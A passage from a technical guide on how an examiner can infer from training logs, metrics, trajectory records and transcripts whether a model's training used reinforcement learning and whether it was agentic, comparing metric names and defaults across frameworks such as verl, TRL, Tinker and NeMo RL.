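To track the age of the data, verl counts the old samples that the trainer used, in `fully_async/count/stale_samples_processed`, and Prime Intellect's software logs `scheduler/async_level`. RLinf's *Async Proximal Policy Optimization (Async PPO)* describes software that tracks the policy version behind each sample and filters out samples that are too old. AsyncWebRL's *Async System Design* describes a system that drops trajectories exceeding a similar limit, `max_head_offpolicyness`. The system's workers also pause during each weight transfer, so regular pauses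 are another sign to look for.

A single trajectory can come from several versions of the policy. With the `partial_rollout` setting, verl interrupts unfinished answers when new weights arrive and continues them afterwards. It logs the share of such answers and the largest number of versions that any one answer spans. Laminar avoids mixing versions within a trajectory by letting each worker fetch new weights when it is ready, so the log of such a run may not show all the workers updating together.

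An entry for the age of the weights is strong evidence of RL, because text in a fixed dataset has no policy version to go out of date. A count of zero isn't evidence against RL, since synchronous runs use only fresh samples. Sheng and colleagues warn that old samples can slow learning. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 80 steps, allowing a lag of up to eight versions cut the time from 52 hours to 34, and the model's MATH500 score was almost unchanged, at 84.7% compared with 84.4%.

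### Corrections for mismatched software

To correct for the mismatch between the rollout engine's probabilities and the training engine's, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2025) proposes truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

w = min(π_train / π_rollout, C)

where π_train and π_rollout are the token's probabilities in the two engines and C is a cap. Suppose the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.12 and the rollout engine gives it 0.10. The rollout engine writes this token less often than the trainer's policy would, so each appearance counts 1.2 times. If the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio is 3, but verl's default cap of 2 limits the weight to 2. The cap prevents a few unlikely tokens from dominating the update.

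Some software instead discards tokens or whole answers whose ratios are too extreme. Hugging Face offers this in TRL as masked importance sampling, which sets their weights to zero. verl's *Rollout Correction* covers both weighting and rejection. The metrics have the prefix `rollout_corr/` and include the mean and standard deviation of the weights, the share above the upper limit and the share of rejected tokens.

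The mean weight, `rollout_corr/rollout_is_mean`, is a poor measure of the mismatch because it will be close to 1 in a healthy run and in many unhealthy ones. The standard deviation of the weights shows how far apart the engines are. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 in the rollout engine and 0.6 and 0.4 in the training engine. The weights are 1.2 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and they average exactly 1 because the rollout engine samples each token half the time. The average is 1 for any pair of distributions over the same tokens, apart from the effect of the cap.

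In an asynchronous run, the same ratio can also reflect old weights, so a large spread isn't necessarily caused by a software mismatch. If the spread grows with the policy lag, old weights probably explain much of it.

verl leaves these corrections off by default. It also logs simpler comparisons, such as `training/rollout_probs_diff_mean`, only if the developer tells the rollout engine to save its probabilities. Their absence from a log therefore means little.

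Recorded probabilities of the training text under the policy that produced it are hard to explain in an SFT run. SFT raises the probability of the example text whoever wrote it, so the trainer doesn't need them. Text by a human author has no such probabilities to record. If another model wrote the examples, a developer could save its probabilities, but the ordinary SFT loss would not use them.

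## Telling agentic from single-turn training: how much detail the logs need

Once an examiner has established that a run used RL, they still have to find out whether the model acted over many turns or answered once. Reward, entropy and timing curves can look much the same in either case. Most training software records turns in some form, but the more detailed records can contain trade secrets, so a developer will want to hand over as few of them as possible.

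### Five levels of detail

| Record | What it settles | What it leaves open | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job name and loss | Almost nothing, though a loss that keeps crossing zero points to RL | Whether the model took more than one turn | Perhaps a project name |
| All scalar metrics | Usually whether the run was RL, and sometimes the average number of turns | What happened in each turn, and whether an average hides a few long tasks | Learning progress, efficiency, names of rewards and test sets |
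| Resolved configuration and the files it names | Which tools and tasks the developer set up | Whether the model used them | The training recipe, including reward code, tools and data |
| Trajectory records | How many turns each attempt took and how much text came back | What the text was | Success rates and lengths of attempts |
| Full transcripts | What the model did in the saved attempts | What it did in the others | Prompts, tasks, the model's reasoning and the grading |

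A job name such as `agent-v3` doesn't reliably show that a run is agentic, because whoever starts the run can type any name. The loss doesn't reliably distinguish agentic from single-turn training either, because a trainer can calculate it the same way for one turn as for twenty.

Scalar metrics can reveal more than a developer expects, because their names alone can show a competitor what the developer tests and rewards. verl includes the dataset's name in the name of each validation metric, and TRL includes the name of each reward function. The developer could replace these names with codes without affecting the evidence about turns.

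Batch averages can also hide instability that builds up over a long task. Microsoft (2026) describes a case that arises when tool calls lead a model into situations its reference policy would rarely reach. Overall entropy, reward and KL curves may not show it.

The configuration shows what the developer allowed, which may differ from what the model did. *oss agentic rl reproduction*, a blog post about training a model to use a terminal, gives limits of 16 turns per attempt, 2,048 tokens per turn and about 16,000 tokens of context. Sixteen full-length turns would need 32,768 tokens, which exceeds the context limit. The settings also don't show how many turns the model took, and it might have finished most tasks in three.

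Trajectory records consist mostly of numbers. In Thinking Machines' Tinker service, each record also identifies the training step, the group and the `split`, which separates training from evaluation. These records show more about turns than the configuration does, and much less about how to repeat the training. If a developer refuses to hand over the configuration, an examiner can still learn a good deal from the records. A developer's own code could put task names or text in the tag and log fields, so the developer and examiner might agree to remove those fields first.

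Full transcripts are the most revealing record and often the hardest to obtain. By default, TRL doesn't log completions, and verl neither records traces nor saves rollouts. verl's *Trace Function Usage Instructions* warns that traces can reach dozens of gigabytes a day. Alibaba Cloud sells an RL training service, and its guide to the service's logs, *Reinforcement learning observability and metrics*, recommends switching tracing off for large production runs to save money, which loses the replay of trajectories and the details of tool calls. The runs that matter most to an inspector may therefore have no transcripts unless someone asks for them in advance.

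Saved transcripts can also be hard to read. TRL strips special tokens from its saved table of completions, and because many chat formats use those tokens to separate turns, the model's text and the tool's output can run together. If a developer sends verl's traces to MLflow, verl can't link them to the run's metrics, so the examiner has to match the two by experiment name and step number.

### Signs of many turns

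Several training programs log how often the model stopped to receive outside input, but they use different names for this metric and log it under different conditions. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.experience.rollouts* (2025) shows how its NeMo RL software counts turns and tokens, and Alibaba Cloud publishes a list of its service's metrics. The table compares both with verl, TRL and Tinker.

| Sign | Software and metric | When the software records it |
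|---|---|---|
| Turns per trajectory | verl: `num_turns/mean` | In multi-turn runs, according to its documentation |
| | NeMo RL: `avg_turns_per_sample` | In any rollout, even with one turn |
| | Alibaba Cloud: `trajectory/num_turns/mean` | With or without tracing |
| Tool calls per trajectory | TRL: `tools/call_frequency` | When the trainer has tools |
| | verl: `tool_call_counts/mean` | When the rollout data include the counts |
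| Tokens written per turn | Tinker: `ac_tokens_per_turn` | In single-turn runs too |
| Text received from outside | NeMo RL: `mean_env_tokens_per_sample` | In any rollout, even with one turn |
| | Tinker: `ob_len`, in the trajectory records | For every turn |

Some software counts turns without using the word. RLinf, for example, logs the number of environment steps in an episode as `env/episode_len`.

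Frameworks also count turns differently. PopSoda2002's *[perf] feat* (2025), a proposed change to verl, defines the count in a code comment as chat turns "including user, assistant, tool", so one question and one answer count as two. If the model writes eight times and receives seven tool results in between, verl counts 16 turns (one user message, eight model messages and seven tool messages), while NeMo RL would count eight. If `num_turns` stays at exactly 2 in a verl log, the training is single-turn, even though the metric is present.

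TRL's tool metrics are easy to miss because Hugging Face's documentation from mid-2026 leaves them out of its list of logged metrics. The trainer's code as of April 2026, Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, logs `tools/call_frequency`, the average number of tool calls per trajectory, and `tools/failure_frequency`, the share of those calls that failed. It logs both whenever the trainer has tools, which include any methods of an environment that the developer passes through `environment_factory`. A call frequency of zero means that the model had tools and didn't call them.

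Missing tool metrics are harder to interpret. TRL lets developers replace its generation code with their own `rollout_func`, which could run a whole agent without passing any tools to the trainer, and TRL would then log neither metric. The absence of both suggests single-turn training only if the script has no `rollout_func` and the installed version of TRL is recent enough to log them.

The number of tool calls also doesn't show the number of turns, because TRL lets a model make several calls in one turn. Seven calls per trajectory could mean seven turns, with the model reading each result before making the next call, or one turn with seven calls. A code change to TRL's experimental asynchronous trainer adds separate records for each turn and each tool call, which would distinguish these cases in runs that use it.

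On its own, the number of tokens per turn does little to distinguish agentic from single-turn training. Thinking Machines' *Your first RL run* lists `ac_tokens_per_turn` among the metrics to watch, but the model in that example answers each question once, so each trajectory has one turn and the metric is the length of the answer.

The same run logs its reward as `env/all/reward/total`, but the `env/` prefix is not evidence that the training was agentic, because Tinker treats every task as an environment. Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.rl* includes the class `ProblemEnv`, a single-turn question-and-answer environment. Thinking Machines' *Env and EnvGroupBuilder* presents it as a shortcut for most RL tasks with checkable rewards, including maths and code.

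Text from the environment is a better sign of agentic training, but only if there is a lot of it. NeMo RL records the environment's reply even when the attempt ends after one turn, so a run on maths questions could log several environment tokens per trajectory just because the environment returns a short verdict on each answer. Thousands of tokens per trajectory would be much harder to explain that way.

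### Masks over tool output

In multi-turn training, the software has to keep track of which tokens the model wrote. TRL does this with a mask, a list that has a 1 for each token from the model and a 0 for each token from a tool. It multiplies each token's loss by its mask value, so tool output doesn't count toward the loss. If the model writes 500 tokens, receives 1,000 from a tool and writes 500 more, the mask has 500 ones, 1,000 zeros and another 500 ones.

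Each block of zeros between two blocks of ones marks an input from outside, so an examiner with the mask can count the turns without reading any text. A single-turn answer has only ones. Other software marks excluded tokens differently. Twinkle's *Multi-Turn Rollout*, for example, describes a training library that labels them −100.

The mask shows the turn structure but not whether the training was RL, because SFT on stored agent transcripts normally masks the tool output too. The examiner still needs evidence that the current policy generated the text and that rewards for that text affected the update.

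TRL's mask also has exceptions. A custom `rollout_func` can supply its own mask under the name `env_mask`. If it doesn't, and the trainer has no tools, TRL treats everything the function returns as the model's writing, including any tool output. In the April 2026 code, when a tool result pushes a trajectory past the model's maximum input length, TRL sets the mask to one for the part of the result it keeps, so those tokens count towards both the loss and the completion length.

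### Two runs with the same completion length

Suppose two TRL runs both log a `completions/mean_length` of 4,000 tokens. In one, the model writes a single 4,000-token answer. In the other, it works in a terminal for eight turns, writing 500 tokens in each. The terminal returns 1,000 tokens after each of the first seven turns, so the whole trajectory after the prompt has 11,000 tokens. TRL calculates the length by summing a mask that marks the model's tokens with 1 and the terminal's with 0, so it counts 8 × 500 = 4,000 tokens and excludes the terminal's 7,000.

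NVIDIA's software can produce the same confusion. When it exports metrics to a monitoring system, it bases `rl.response.length.mean` on the number of tokens the model generated, so this figure would also be 4,000 for both runs. verl's documentation describes `response_length/mean` only as the average response length, so an examiner would have to check the code to see whether it includes tool output.

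If a developer trained the same two models with different software, the logs would show these values:

| Metric | One answer | Eight turns |
|---|---|---|
| TRL `completions/mean_length` | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| TRL `tools/call_frequency` | No entry | 7, with one call per turn |
| verl `num_turns/mean` | 2 or no entry | 16 |
| NeMo RL `mean_gen_tokens_per_sample` | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| NeMo RL `avg_turns_per_sample` | 1 | 8 |
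| NeMo RL `mean_env_tokens_per_sample` | A few at most | About 7,000 |
| Tinker `ac_tokens_per_turn` | 4,000 | 500 |

Tinker's average of 500 tokens per turn could also come from a single-turn run with 500-token answers. To work out the number of turns, the examiner also needs the average number of tokens per trajectory, here 4,000, which divided by 500 gives 8.

The trajectory record separates the two runs without any such calculation. For the single answer, Tinker's record would have one step. If the prompt has 300 tokens and the model sees the whole conversation at every turn, the record for the terminal task would look like this:

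| `step_idx` | `ob_len` (input) | `ac_len` (output) | `episode_done` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 500 | false |
| 1 | 1,800 | 500 | false |
| 2 | 3,300 | 500 | false |
| … | … | … | … |
| 7 | 10,800 | 500 | true |

The input lengths also show how much text came from outside the model. Between the first two steps the input grew by 1,500 tokens. The model wrote 500 of them, and the difference of 1,000 came from outside. If a program had only prompted the model to check its answer each time, the difference would be perhaps 10 or 20 tokens and nearly the same at every step. Some chat formats drop the model's earlier reasoning from later inputs, which makes the difference smaller or even negative, so the examiner should check the format before relying on exact numbers.

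TRL's scalar metrics also contain a less obvious clue to agentic training. The `max_completion_length` setting limits the model's text and the tool output together, but `completions/max_length` counts only the model's text. Suppose the limit is 12,000 tokens, and TRL logs 10% of completions as cut off and the longest completion as 5,000 tokens. In single-turn training, an answer that reached the limit would have a logged length of 12,000, so the missing 7,000 tokens were probably tool output. This is only a hint, because an answer can also end early for other reasons, such as a custom stopping rule.

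### How many transcripts to read

Tinker transcribes four groups per step by default. For the other groups, it keeps statistics on each turn but no text. An examiner who reads only the transcripts therefore sees a sample and could miss rare agentic tasks.

Suppose 5% of the groups in a run are agentic and the software picks the four at random. The probability that all four are single-turn is

0.95⁴ = 0.81

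so one step will usually show no sign of agentic training. Over 100 steps the examiner sees 400 groups, and the probability that none of them is agentic is

0.95⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁹

or about one in a billion. Far fewer would be enough for most purposes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one agentic group, an examiner needs about three divided by the agentic share. For a share of 5%, that is 60 groups, or 15 steps. For a share of 0.1%, it is 3,000 groups, or 750 steps.

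These figures depend on random selection, but Thinking Machines gives the number of groups without explaining how the software chooses them. If it takes the first four groups in each batch, the selection is effectively random only when the developer's code shuffles the tasks. If the dataset instead puts maths questions at the start of every batch, all 400 transcripts would be single-turn, and reading another 400 wouldn't help. With 128 groups per step, up to 124 (97%) could be agentic without appearing in any transcript.

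The calculation also assumes that the agentic share stays constant, but developers sometimes begin with easy tasks and add harder ones later. If the terminal tasks appear only in the last 50 steps of a 1,000-step run, an examiner who reads the first 100 steps will find none, regardless of how the software selects its groups. Spreading the sample over the whole run reduces this risk.

The examiner can count turns without sampling, because the trajectory records cover every attempt. The examiner can then use the transcripts to check that the records are right and to see what the turns contained. If a record has eight steps, its transcript should have eight separate passages written by the model.

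It would be better for the examiner to choose the groups after the run, from transcripts of everything. The developer would have to store all the transcripts but show only the selected ones. In a run of 1,000 steps with 128 groups each, 60 groups make up less than 0.05% of the text. Storage is a fairly weak objection, since a day of verl's traces may take up no more space than a few saved copies of a 14-billion-parameter model. But the volume could be much larger for frontier agents. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a comparison of 16 RL libraries, notes that the system used to train MiniMax-M2.5 handles contexts of up to 200,000 tokens.

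### Borderline cases

Even with perfect logs, whether a run counts as agentic depends on the definition. One definition could include any run where the model calls a tool. Another could include any run where the model receives outside input and writes again before the scorer grades the attempt. A narrower one would require the model to change something outside the conversation, such as files on a computer, and then work with the result.

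| Case | Calls a tool | Gets a reply and continues | Changes something outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that only grades finished code | No | No | No |
| Calculator called within one answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conversation with a simulated user, no tools | No | Yes | No |
| Mixed run, 5% terminal tasks | Yes, in 5% | Yes, in 5% | Yes, in 5% |

Training that uses a sandbox only for grading is single-turn under all three rules. The model writes a program, the sandbox runs it against some tests, and the result becomes a reward that never enters the model's context. verl configures the two uses of a sandbox separately, with `reward.sandbox_fusion.url` for grading and `tool_config_path` for the model's tools. Alibaba Cloud's traces also separate calls made during the rollout from calls made during scoring.

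An examiner should still check what each call did. In Alibaba Cloud's example, the function `response_scorer` appears as a tool call within the rollout, although it is used for scoring. The training would count as agentic if the software returned the test results to the model and let it revise the program. The sandbox and the tests might be identical, but the trajectory records would then have more than one step.

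A model that calls a calculator within one answer writes a sum, receives the result and finishes the answer. It has taken two turns, because it wrote twice with an input in between, even though a reader sees a single answer. TRL would show about one tool call per trajectory, and verl would count four messages. Training of this kind is agentic under the two broader rules, and developers use the word that way too. TRL's documentation illustrates "Agent Training" with a function that multiplies two numbers, and Alibaba Cloud's `agentic-rl-example` project trains a model to use a calculator.

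The narrower rule excludes it, which seems right if the purpose is to find models that have practised operating computers. A calculator gives the same answer to the same sum, whatever the model did before. Hugging Face's guide to environments for TRL makes a similar distinction. It describes tools as stateless, with each call independent of the others, while environments keep state between turns and let the agent's actions affect what it sees next.

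But the way a developer passes a function to TRL doesn't show which it is, because a function listed under `tools` can still run shell commands and change files on disk.

In a multi-turn conversation without tools, a second model might play a customer with a complaint, and the policy might have ten turns to resolve it. The turn count would be high and there would be no tool calls, but the trajectory records would resemble those of an agent that reads short outputs. If agentic training must involve tools or effects outside the conversation, this run is multi-turn but not agentic.

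A rule based only on turns would include the run with a simulated customer, along with runs in which a program just tells the model to try again. That is probably too broad for a rule about operating computers. But a regulator worried about manipulation might want to include the simulated customer, because the model is practising how to change what someone else says and does. The regulator could tell these two kinds of run apart only by reading the transcripts.

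NVIDIA's code allows a developer to train on maths, code and multi-turn games in the same run. Suppose that in such a mixed run, 95% of trajectories have one turn and 5% have twenty. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 turns. A run in which almost every answer includes one call to a calculator would have nearly the same average. But the maximum would be 20 in the mixed run and about 2 in the other, so an examiner who has only scalar metrics should check `num_turns/max` or `max_turns_per_sample` as well as the average.

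The metrics may not show which tasks had the long trajectories. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.telemetry.metrics*, the documentation for part of its environment software, describes metrics that have no labels, so an examiner can't separate them by task. The trajectory records avoid this problem because they list each attempt separately.

A mixed run includes agentic training, and the finding should give the agentic share, with its unit, rather than a single label for the whole run. If the single-turn answers average 1,000 tokens and each of the twenty turns averages 500, agentic trajectories that make up 5% of the attempts account for 34% of the text the model wrote. A rule that exempts runs with less than 10% agentic training would exempt this run if the share were measured in attempts, but not if it were measured in tokens.

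### The smallest set of records

A single transcript of the model running commands and reading the results is enough to show that a run included agentic training, provided that the trainer used that trajectory in an update. To show that the run included none, the examiner has to account for every trajectory.

Three records together can support either finding:

- the trajectory records for the whole run, with the number of turns and the tokens written and received in each
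- a few scalar metrics for each step, including the gradient norm and a measure of the advantages, with the settings for prompts per step and answers per prompt
- full transcripts of about 60 groups that the examiner picks at random from the whole run, plus any with unusually many turns

The examiner needs the trajectory records because only they cover every attempt without averaging, but could manage without their tags and logs, and doesn't need the text of the prompts.

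An evaluation could produce the same trajectories, so the examiner needs the scalar metrics to connect those attempts to training. Non-zero advantages and gradients at the same steps show that the trainer was computing updates from scored attempts. The examiner can use the two settings to check that the set is complete. With 128 prompts and eight answers to each, every step should have 1,024 records. If a step has only 973, the missing 51 could all be agentic attempts, which would be about 5% of the total. The gap may have an innocent cause, such as failed attempts or a filter that removes groups with identical rewards, but the developer would have to explain it before the examiner could rule out agentic training.

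The transcripts show what each turn consisted of. Without them, the examiner couldn't tell a terminal from a simulated customer or a calculator that returns long outputs, and so couldn't apply any rule narrower than a count of turns. The sample of 60 is enough to check a typical record and to find a kind of task that makes up 5% of the groups. The examiner can use the trajectory records to locate rarer tasks if those tasks have unusually many turns.

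The developer can keep the learning rate, the reward code and the rest of the dataset private. The tool file can usually stay private too, because the transcripts show the calls and their results. If a call's effect isn't clear from its result, for example because the function returns only "done", the examiner can ask for that function's code.

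## Agent-task evaluations logged during training

Many developers test a model on agent tasks during training and log the scores beside the training metrics. An evaluation tests a checkpoint on tasks kept out of the training data, and its scores, unlike rewards, normally don't affect the weight updates. The log entries are easy to mistake for evidence of agentic training because they can include turn counts and success rates.

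The task code doesn't separate evaluation from training. In Tinker, a single environment class can serve both, according to Thinking Machines' *Benchmarks Guide*.

### What the entries look like

verl logs its main validation scores under `val-core/` and supporting ones under `val-aux/`, followed by the data source and the metric. For example, `val-core/terminal_tasks/acc/mean@4` would be the average accuracy over four attempts at each task in a dataset named `terminal_tasks`. A name ending in `best@4` would take the best of the four attempts instead.

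verl also logs `val-aux/num_turns/mean`, the average number of turns on the validation tasks. An examiner can compare it with the turn count for the training data. If verl counts both the same way, with one question and one answer making two turns, the combinations suggest the following:

| Training `num_turns/mean` | Validation `val-aux/num_turns/mean` | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or no entry | 2 | Single-turn training and single-turn tests |
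| 2 or no entry | 30 | Single-turn training with agent tests |
| 30 | 30 | Multi-turn training and multi-turn tests |
| 30 | 2 | Multi-turn training with single-turn tests |

verl's reference lists no separate tool or turn settings for validation. A tool list in the configuration may therefore be there only for the validation tasks. To find out, the examiner can compare the `agent_name` columns in the files named by `data.train_files` and `data.val_files`.

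By default, verl tests the model before the first step (`trainer.val_before_train` is true) but not at intervals afterwards (`trainer.test_freq` is −1). A log with validation scores only at step 0 is therefore normal.

Tinker puts evaluations in separate files. An evaluator named `terminal` could produce `eval_terminal_iteration_000020_rollout_summaries.jsonl`, beside a training file that starts with `train_iteration_000020`. Both files list the steps of each trajectory, so the examiner can count turns in either. However, Thinking Machines lists the evaluation file only for evaluators of type `RLTestSetEvaluator`. Others may leave only a score in the metrics file.

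Prime Intellect's *Training* describes metrics named `eval/{env}/avg@k` and `eval/{env}/pass@k`, which the software logs every 100 steps by default. The `pass@k` metric estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Each environment also has its own log file, under `envs/train/` or `envs/eval/`.

The same evaluation can give very different scores depending on how unfinished attempts are counted. In an example from Thinking Machines, a model scores 81.7% when attempts that ran out of tokens or hit an error count as failures, and 95.6% when they are left out. Dividing the first score by the second shows that about 15% of attempts never finished. Agent tasks have more ways to end early, so an examiner should check which score the log contains.

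### Settings that mark an agent task

An agent task needs something for the model to act on and limits on how long it can act. Harbor, a framework for running such tasks, keeps these settings in `task.toml`. Its sample file specifies a container image (a packaged copy of the files and programs the task starts with) and a tool server, and gives the agent 120 seconds. Prime Intellect's *Configuration* describes limits for each agent and separate tables for training and evaluation environments.

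| Setting | Examples | Could a single-turn task have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | verl `multi_turn.tool_config_path`; Harbor `environment.mcp_servers` | Only if the model never uses them |
| Turn limit | verl `multi_turn.max_assistant_turns`; Prime Intellect `env.agent.max_turns` | Yes, if the limit is 1 |
| Time limit | Harbor `agent.timeout_sec`; Tinker `timeout_seconds` | Yes |
| Container or sandbox | Harbor `environment.docker_image`; Tinker `sandbox_factory` | Yes, to run finished code |

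A time limit alone is weak evidence of an agent-task evaluation. Tinker's sample settings allow 1,800 seconds for an agent benchmark, but its defaults for one reasoning model allow the same time on any benchmark. Tinker's `max_trajectory_tokens` setting, which limits the total tokens across all turns, is a better sign. The sample for agent benchmarks sets it to 60,000, with a separate limit of 8,192 tokens each time the model generates text.

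### Published curves

Some developers publish agent scores from successive steps of a training run. *T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes how Tencent trained a 122-billion-parameter model to use a terminal. Tencent tested the model every ten steps on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 terminal tasks graded by programs that check the result. The model scored 49.4% before RL and 56.2% at step 10. It stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% from step 20 to step 60, then reached 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110.

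The mean reward rose from 0.250 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps, then stayed between 0.34 and 0.36 while the benchmark score rose further. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model was passing different tests rather than more of them.

They give limits of 60 turns and 3,600 seconds per attempt. But they also report that the final model averaged 94.4 turns and mention a ceiling of 500, so at least one evaluation must have used different limits. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.8% on the same benchmark in their set-up and 70.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. A sudden jump in a logged curve may therefore come from a change in the test set-up rather than from training.

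Scores can also fall during training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to fix bugs in code repositories. They tested it every ten steps on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and averaged three runs for each training set. With the original training tasks, the score peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80. With a training set that excluded or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes, the final score was 53.0%. A third training set, which left out tasks the starting model never solved, produced the highest training reward but a final score of 49.3%.

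In a bug-fixing run from *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), the reward jumped after about 40 steps, just as validation performance began to decline. By then the model had been through the training data roughly once, so it may have begun to memorise the tasks.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) plots a commercial coding model's scores during RL. Both the average score and the best of several attempts rose on a held-out set and on CursorBench, a benchmark Cursor built from its engineers' coding sessions. The final model scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for the model Cursor started from. That gain isn't all due to RL, because Cursor first continued pretraining the model on code.

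### What the scores prove

All these developers used RL on agent tasks, but evaluation scores alone wouldn't show that. The scores show that the developer was measuring agent ability and had a working environment for it. Even a rising curve doesn't prove agentic training. In Tencent's case, SFT had already raised the Terminal-Bench score from 43.8% to 49.4%.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes using RL to train a model on code repair with an "agentless" method, in which software fixes the order of the work and the model doesn't choose its own commands. The model also got better at fixing code as an agent. The developers ran agentic RL separately, with up to 200 turns per attempt. If they had logged agent scores during the agentless training, the curve could have looked much like one from an agentic run.

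SFT software can run the same evaluations. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 204* uses the same accuracy test every 50 steps in an SFT run and every 10 steps in an RL run. The tutorial also includes a test that measures how well the model predicts held-out text, without generating anything. Tinker's RL configuration doesn't accept this type of test, so finding one in a Tinker configuration points to SFT.

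Prime Intellect's SFT software can produce many of the same traces as an agentic RL run. If the developer adds an evaluation section to the settings, the software starts an inference server, an environment server for each set of test tasks, and a process that runs the tests. The trainer sends its weights to the inference server whenever a test is due.

These transfers are much rarer than in RL. Prime Intellect's sample settings test the model every 25 steps, so a 1,000-step SFT run would send weights 41 times, including once at the start. Each test uses 32 tasks, which makes 1,312 attempts over the whole run at one attempt per task. An RL run with 128 prompts per step and eight answers to each would produce 1,024 attempts in a single step. The SFT run would have environment logs under `envs/eval/` but none under `envs/train/`.

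The examiner needs evidence from the training side, such as a terminal environment in the table of training sources, to show that the training itself was agentic. If the training and evaluation tables list the same task set, the examiner should also check whether they use different parts of it. If the parts overlap, the scores may partly reflect memorised tasks.

### When evaluation steers training

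An evaluation can shape the finished model without changing any weights, usually because developers use its scores to choose a checkpoint. For each run, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best score on their 100 test tasks, then measured it on 397 others. In runs on the original training tasks, that checkpoint came from step 20 or 30 of 80. Records from after the chosen step describe training that did not affect the selected model, so an examiner needs to know which checkpoint the developer released.

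*Terminal-RSI* (2026) reports a more complicated checkpoint selection. Its developers tested checkpoints on four versions of Terminal-Bench and discarded some branches of training. They trained the last stage to step 20 but kept step 18 as the final model. At step 20, scores on three of the four versions were 2.4 to 3.0 points lower than at step 18.

A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest score tends to pick one that was lucky on the test. Testing the chosen checkpoint on separate tasks keeps that luck out of the final score. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) chose checkpoints by their success on validation tasks and kept Terminal-Bench for the final scores. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can train other agents, forbids training on its 73 development tasks but allows using them to choose a checkpoint. Those tasks also make up half of the final score,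 so some of the luck may remain in it.

Small evaluations make results harder to compare. Verma found that the ranking of results changed when an evaluation grew from 36 to 500 samples. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 independent samples and about 2 with 500.

Evaluation can also determine what the model learns from. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which an AI model, Qwen-3.8-Max, managed another model's SFT. The first version learned from 16,000 demonstrations and solved 5 of 50 Terminal-Bench tasks. Qwen then gave more weight to demonstrations that included self-checking and trained a new version from the same starting model. Qwen selected this version because it solved 9 of 50 tasks, although chance could easily produce a difference of four.

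If a run ends well short of its planned number of steps, soon after an evaluation score drops, the developer may have stopped it because of the drop. Manual stops don't appear in the configuration, so the examiner would have to compare the planned total with the last logged step.

Choosing a checkpoint by its score doesn't turn SFT into RL, because the scores only select among weights that SFT has already produced. Picking one of eight checkpoints also uses at most three bits of information (log₂ 8), whereas each of Zhang and colleagues' RL runs scored 10,240 attempts as pass or fail, which could supply up to 10,240 bits. The scores have more influence when developers repeatedly change the training data, since each new version learns from examples chosen in response to the last result.

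### Runs with no agent evaluations

A training log may lack agent evaluations because the developer ran them in a separate job, so their absence doesn't show that the training was single-turn or that the developer never tested the model as an agent. AWS's *Model evaluation* describes submitting an evaluation job after multi-turn RL training. Cursor tests its models during training but uses a separate service with its own GPUs, so an examiner who receives only the trainer's log could miss those tests.

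An evaluation interval of 100 steps in a configuration file doesn't prove that anyone tested the model every 100 steps. ServiceNow's *Evaluations* explains that its Fast-LLM software can run the same evaluations during training or later, from the same configuration file, and that it ignores the interval when they run later.

An examiner can use checkpoints to find separate evaluations. Tinker's evaluation store records the checkpoint's path and the benchmark names, so the examiner can match that path to the ones in the training run's `checkpoints.jsonl`. AWS's evaluator can take its settings from a completed training job that the developer names. If the developer has kept the checkpoints but not the test results, someone could rerun the agent tests, although the new scores would show only what the model can do, not how it learned to do it.

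## Which signs survive when the names are changed

Unfamiliar metric names in a log usually have an innocent explanation. Developers of training software choose their own names and sometimes change them between versions, and a laboratory with private software has no reason to follow anyone else's naming. An examiner therefore needs tests that use only the numbers.

### One quantity, several names

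| Quantity | verl | TRL | Tinker | RLinf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | `critic/rewards/mean` | `reward` | `env/all/reward/total` | `rollout/rewards` |
| Policy entropy | `actor/entropy` | `entropy` | `entropy` | `train/entropy_loss` |
| A KL divergence | `actor/ppo_kl` | `kl` | `kl_sample_train_v1` | `train/actor/approx_kl` |
| Length | `response_length/mean` | `completions/mean_length` | `ac_tokens_per_turn` | `env/episode_len`, in environment steps |
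| Time per step | `timing_s/step` | `step_time` | under `time/` | under `time/` |

Some of these names are misleading. verl logs rewards under `critic/` even when the run has no critic, and the metric that RLinf calls `train/entropy_loss` is the policy entropy. The metrics in the KL row make different comparisons. TRL measures the distance from the reference policy, while verl and RLinf compare the policy before and after an update. Tinker's name suggests a comparison between the sampling and training probabilities.

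Metric names also change within TRL itself. In early 2025, Hugging Face listed the average answer length as `completion_length`, which later became `completions/mean_length`. The name `reward_std` stayed the same, but its definition changed. It was originally the average spread of rewards within groups of answers to one prompt, and by mid-2026 it was the spread over the whole batch. Identical runs logged in different years can therefore have different `reward_std` values.

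Metrics named "rewards" can also appear in runs that don't use reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on stored pairs of a better and a worse answer, without generating new ones. Hugging Face's DPO trainer still logs `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected`. It computes these values without a scorer, by subtracting the reference policy's log probability for an answer from the policy's and multiplying the result by a coefficient.

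### Ranking the signs

The signs in a log differ in how much an RL run would lose without them.

| Sign | What an RL run would lose without it |
|---|---|
| Labels, such as metric and job names | Nothing |
| Optional quantities, such as KL, entropy and the clipped share | Some stability or some warning of trouble |
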